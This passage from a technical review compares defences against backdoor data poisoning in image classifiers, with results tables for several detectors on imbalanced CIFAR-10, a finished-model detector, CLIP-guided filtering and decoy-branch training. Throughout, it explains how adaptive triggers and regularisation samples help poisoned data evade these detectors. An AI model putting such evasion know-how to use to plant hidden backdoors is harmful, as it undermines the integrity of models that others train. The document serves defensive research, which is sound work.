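A payload sample that keeps much of its original content should be hard to rebuild from clean images of the target class, which may be why Adaptive-Blend fails to hide such samples here. SCR still depends on identifying the target class correctly. When Yang and colleagues removed the flagging in step 3 and filtered every class, the average false positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%. They leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

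### Both attacks on unbalanced data

Real datasets rarely have classes of equal size. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve existing defences using a PreActResNet-18 and versions of CIFAR-10 with one large class and nine small ones. The attacker relabels images from the small classes as the large one. The imbalance ratio is the size of the large class divided by that of a small one. Every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The cells again give the share of poisoned images found and the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

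| Detector | Plain patch, ratio 2 | Adaptive-Patch, ratio 2 | Adaptive-Blend, ratio 2 | Plain patch, ratio 100 | Adaptive-Patch, ratio 100 | Adaptive-Blend, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6%, 1.2% | 11.7%, 2.8% | 16.1%, 3.9% | 29.7%, 5.3% | 6.7%, 3.2% | 20.3%, 5.2% |
| Activation clustering | 56.1%, 16.1% | 20.7%, 17.3% | 21.3%, 12.6% | 39.2%, 0.4% | 4.6%, 0.1% | 10.5%, 4.6% |
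| Confusion training | 75.1%, 12.6% | 68.7%, 0.6% | 77.2%, 8.5% | 0.0%, 14.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 9.3%, 9.3% |
| ASSET | 53.3%, 31.4% | 32.9%, 36.9% | 65.9%, 22.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 21.9%, 22.8% | 17.6%, 6.4% |
| TED | 96.2%, 4.8% | 86.0%, 13.6% | 83.9%, 14.0% | 76.9%, 9.3% | 50.5%, 20.0% | 49.4%, 22.3% |
| RPP | 96.7%, 3.2% | 87.4%, 4.9% | 86.7%, 11.2% | 100%, 9.2% | 66.1%, 15.9% | 69.2%, 15.4% |

At a ratio of 2, the adaptive design most affected the two 2018 filters, which found less than half as much adaptive poison as ordinary patch poison. It hardly affected confusion training, which still found 69% to 77% of the payload. Independent testers thus confirmed a partial recovery, though one well below the 96% that the method's developers reported on balanced data.

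In tests by Lin and colleagues, ASSET did not match its originally reported results. Against Adaptive-Patch, it flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones, so deleting images at random would have worked better. It also performed poorly against the plain patch, which suggests that the unbalanced data or the settings caused the failure. Lin and colleagues used each method's recommended settings and did not tune them for imbalance.

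The same caution applies at a ratio of 100, where confusion training and ASSET found none of the plain patch poison. Confusion training may have failed because of its schedule, which was designed for far larger datasets. If the large class keeps its 5,000 images, the whole dataset has about 5,450, and the final round trains on a hundredth of it, or roughly 55 images.

TED's results are informative because Lin and colleagues aim to clean training data, where the poisoned images carry only partial or faint triggers, whereas Le and colleagues tested with complete triggers. TED detected more than 80% of the adaptive poison at a ratio of 2, but also flagged about one in seven clean images.

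RPP, short for randomised probability perturbation, adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change:

Δ*P*(*x*) = average over noise ε of ‖*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* + ε)‖∞

Here *p* is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest change in any class's probability. A strong trigger keeps the prediction stable, so a low score is suspicious. The defender computes scores for about 100 clean images and flags any training image that scores below the 5th percentile of those scores.

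RPP's design resembles STRIP's, and regularisation samples weaken both defences by making the model's predictions on triggered images less certain. To test this, Lin and colleagues kept the true labels on a fifth of the triggered images and added noise to their triggers. RPP detected 90.0% of these poisoned images on balanced CIFAR-10 and 61.8% at an imbalance ratio of 100.

RPP also has a guarantee that limits false positives to about 6% at these settings, but its rates exceeded that limit in four of its six cells in the table, ranging from 9.2% to 15.9%. The rates for the plain patch and Adaptive-Patch at a ratio of 2 stayed within the limit. The guarantee assumes that the clean images and the inspected ones come from the same distribution. The network has trained on the inspected images and may give steadier predictions for them, which would produce extra false alarms.

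### Detectors that judge a finished model

All the detectors above classify individual examples. Comparisons often include two other kinds of defence. A finished-model detector takes only a trained network and determines whether it contains a backdoor and for which class. Resistant training tries to produce a clean network from the suspect data. A 98% detection rate for a finished-model detector is the share of models it classifies correctly, so it can't be compared with a filter's removal of 98% of the payload.

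In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) improve MMBD, an existing detector that inspects finished models. For each class, MMBD searches for an input that gives the class the largest possible lead over all the others. A backdoor usually gives its target class an abnormally large lead, but a clean class with very distinctive features can also have a large lead, which hides the target or causes a false alarm.

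Their remedy is to stop the search from using the class's ordinary features. In a simple linear classifier, each class *k* has a weight vector *w_k*, and the detector computes

*l_k* = max *w_k* · *y*, with ‖*y*‖ = 1 and *y* at right angles to every clean example of class *k*

They assume that a clean class's weight vector is a sum of its training examples. The vector then has no component orthogonal to those examples, so *l_k* = 0. The target class's weight vector also includes a contribution from triggered examples. Part of that contribution is orthogonal to the clean examples, so *l_k* is above 0 only for the target class.

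Deep networks don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, so the practical version uses a penalty. The defender takes ten clean images per class and learns which features the network relies on to recognise each class. The search then minimises

−(lead of class *t* over the next class) + λ · *C_t*

where *C_t* measures how similar the candidate input's features are to the ordinary features of class *t*.

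Against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10, this detector was correct in 98% of 50 trials (five runs on each of ten backdoored networks). It gave false alarms in 4% of trials on clean networks. The backdoored networks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.6%, higher than in Qi and colleagues' main test. Yang, Miller and Kesidis report no result for the original MMBD on this attack, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

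They also designed Adaptive-Blend-2 to defeat the penalty by building the trigger from features of the target class, "dog". The trigger is a 16×16-pixel picture of a dog's face, and each poisoned training image has a random 8×8 piece of it blended in at a chosen opacity.

| Opacity | ASR | Similarity of triggered images to the target class | Similarity within the target class | Correct verdicts |
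|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 90% |

At the highest opacity, triggered images were almost as similar to images of real dogs as those were to one another, but the detector still succeeded in 90% of trials. The attack as described uses partial triggers but not regularisation samples, the component that did most to hide Adaptive-Blend from SPECTRE.

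Another experiment in the same paper shows that regularisation samples do weaken detectors that inspect finished models. The attacker poisons images from one source class and adds an equal number of triggered images from other classes, which keep their true labels, much as in TaCT. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | MMBD | MMBD, with regularisation samples | With penalty | With penalty and regularisation samples |
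|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 66% | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Chessboard pattern | 32% | 0% | 78% | 66% |
| One pixel | 68% | 20% | 100% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 12% | 84% | 78% |

The penalty helped in every case, but these source-specific backdoors were harder to detect than Adaptive-Blend. A likely reason is that Adaptive-Blend's trigger works on images of any class, so a search over inputs can find a large lead from the trigger alone.

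### Separating the data with an outside model

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to avoid relying only on the suspect network's features. CLIP is a public model trained on pairs of images and captions, and it can classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class.

The defence gives every training image two scores. One is −log of the probability that CLIP assigns to the image's given label, which is high when the label looks wrong. The other is the same quantity from the suspect network after five epochs, which is low when the network has learned the image unusually quickly. The defender sorts the images by their rank on each score:

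- An image is probably triggered if it is in the top 10% on CLIP's score or the bottom 10% on the network's.
- An image is probably clean if it is outside the top 20% on CLIP's score and outside the bottom 20% on the network's.

The defender then fine-tunes the network to fit the probably clean images, unlearn the labels of the probably triggered ones, and bring its predictions on those triggered images closer to CLIP's. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2% and took less than three minutes after ordinary training.

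Adaptive-Blend changes how the suspect network represents payload samples, but their labels are still wrong, so CLIP's score should catch many of them. The small amount of poison is a greater concern. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data in their main tests, whereas Adaptive-Blend's payload is 0.3% of CIFAR-10. The group of probably triggered images always contains at least 5,000 images, so at least 97% of it would be clean.

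Xu and colleagues' own adaptive attack uses partial triggers, as Adaptive-Blend does, but keeps every label correct, so CLIP cannot detect the poisoned images by their labels. The trigger is a wave pattern divided into 16 pieces, and the attack hides a random half of the pieces, reduces the pattern's opacity, or does both. The attack success rate was between 91.1% and 100% without a defence and between 1.0% and 2.4% with the defence. The split missed some weakly triggered images, but Xu and colleagues found that these contained very little of the trigger and that the defence detected all the strongly triggered ones.

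The defence can fail when CLIP classifies the images poorly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CLIP was 13.4% accurate, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and one attack kept an ASR of 100%.

### Training with a decoy branch

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the backdoor form in a small branch of two or three layers, which they add alongside the main network and later throw away. Early in training, this shallow branch learns a trigger faster than the main network, because the same simple pattern always predicts the same label.

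The main network would eventually learn the trigger too, so extra loss terms push the two branches towards different features and different predictions. Another term keeps the small branch learning what it picked up early in training. The defender deletes the small branch after training. The method needs no clean images. On CIFAR-10 it took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training.

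With 10% of the data poisoned, the ASR was at most 1.33% across five attacks, including WaNet, and clean accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 90.0%. All the extra terms were necessary, since every version that left some out had an ASR above 80% against WaNet.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who makes the poison slow to learn. The attacker trains a substitute network and adjusts each poisoned image to keep that network uncertain about it. The ASR was 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it, while clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49%. The low accuracy without the defence may mean that the figures without it come from the substitute network, which trained for only ten epochs. If so, the ASR could have fallen because of the defence or because the triggers failed to carry over to a new network, and the comparison can't separate the two. Zhu and colleagues suggest the second explanation.

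Regularisation samples would challenge the decoy more directly. The small branch captures the backdoor because the trigger alone predicts the label, but in Adaptive-Blend only half of the triggered images carry the target label. Anti-backdoor learning, which also relies on a network learning triggered images quickly, found almost none of the adaptive attacks' payload samples in Qi and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues' main comparison covers ten attacks, but not Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.
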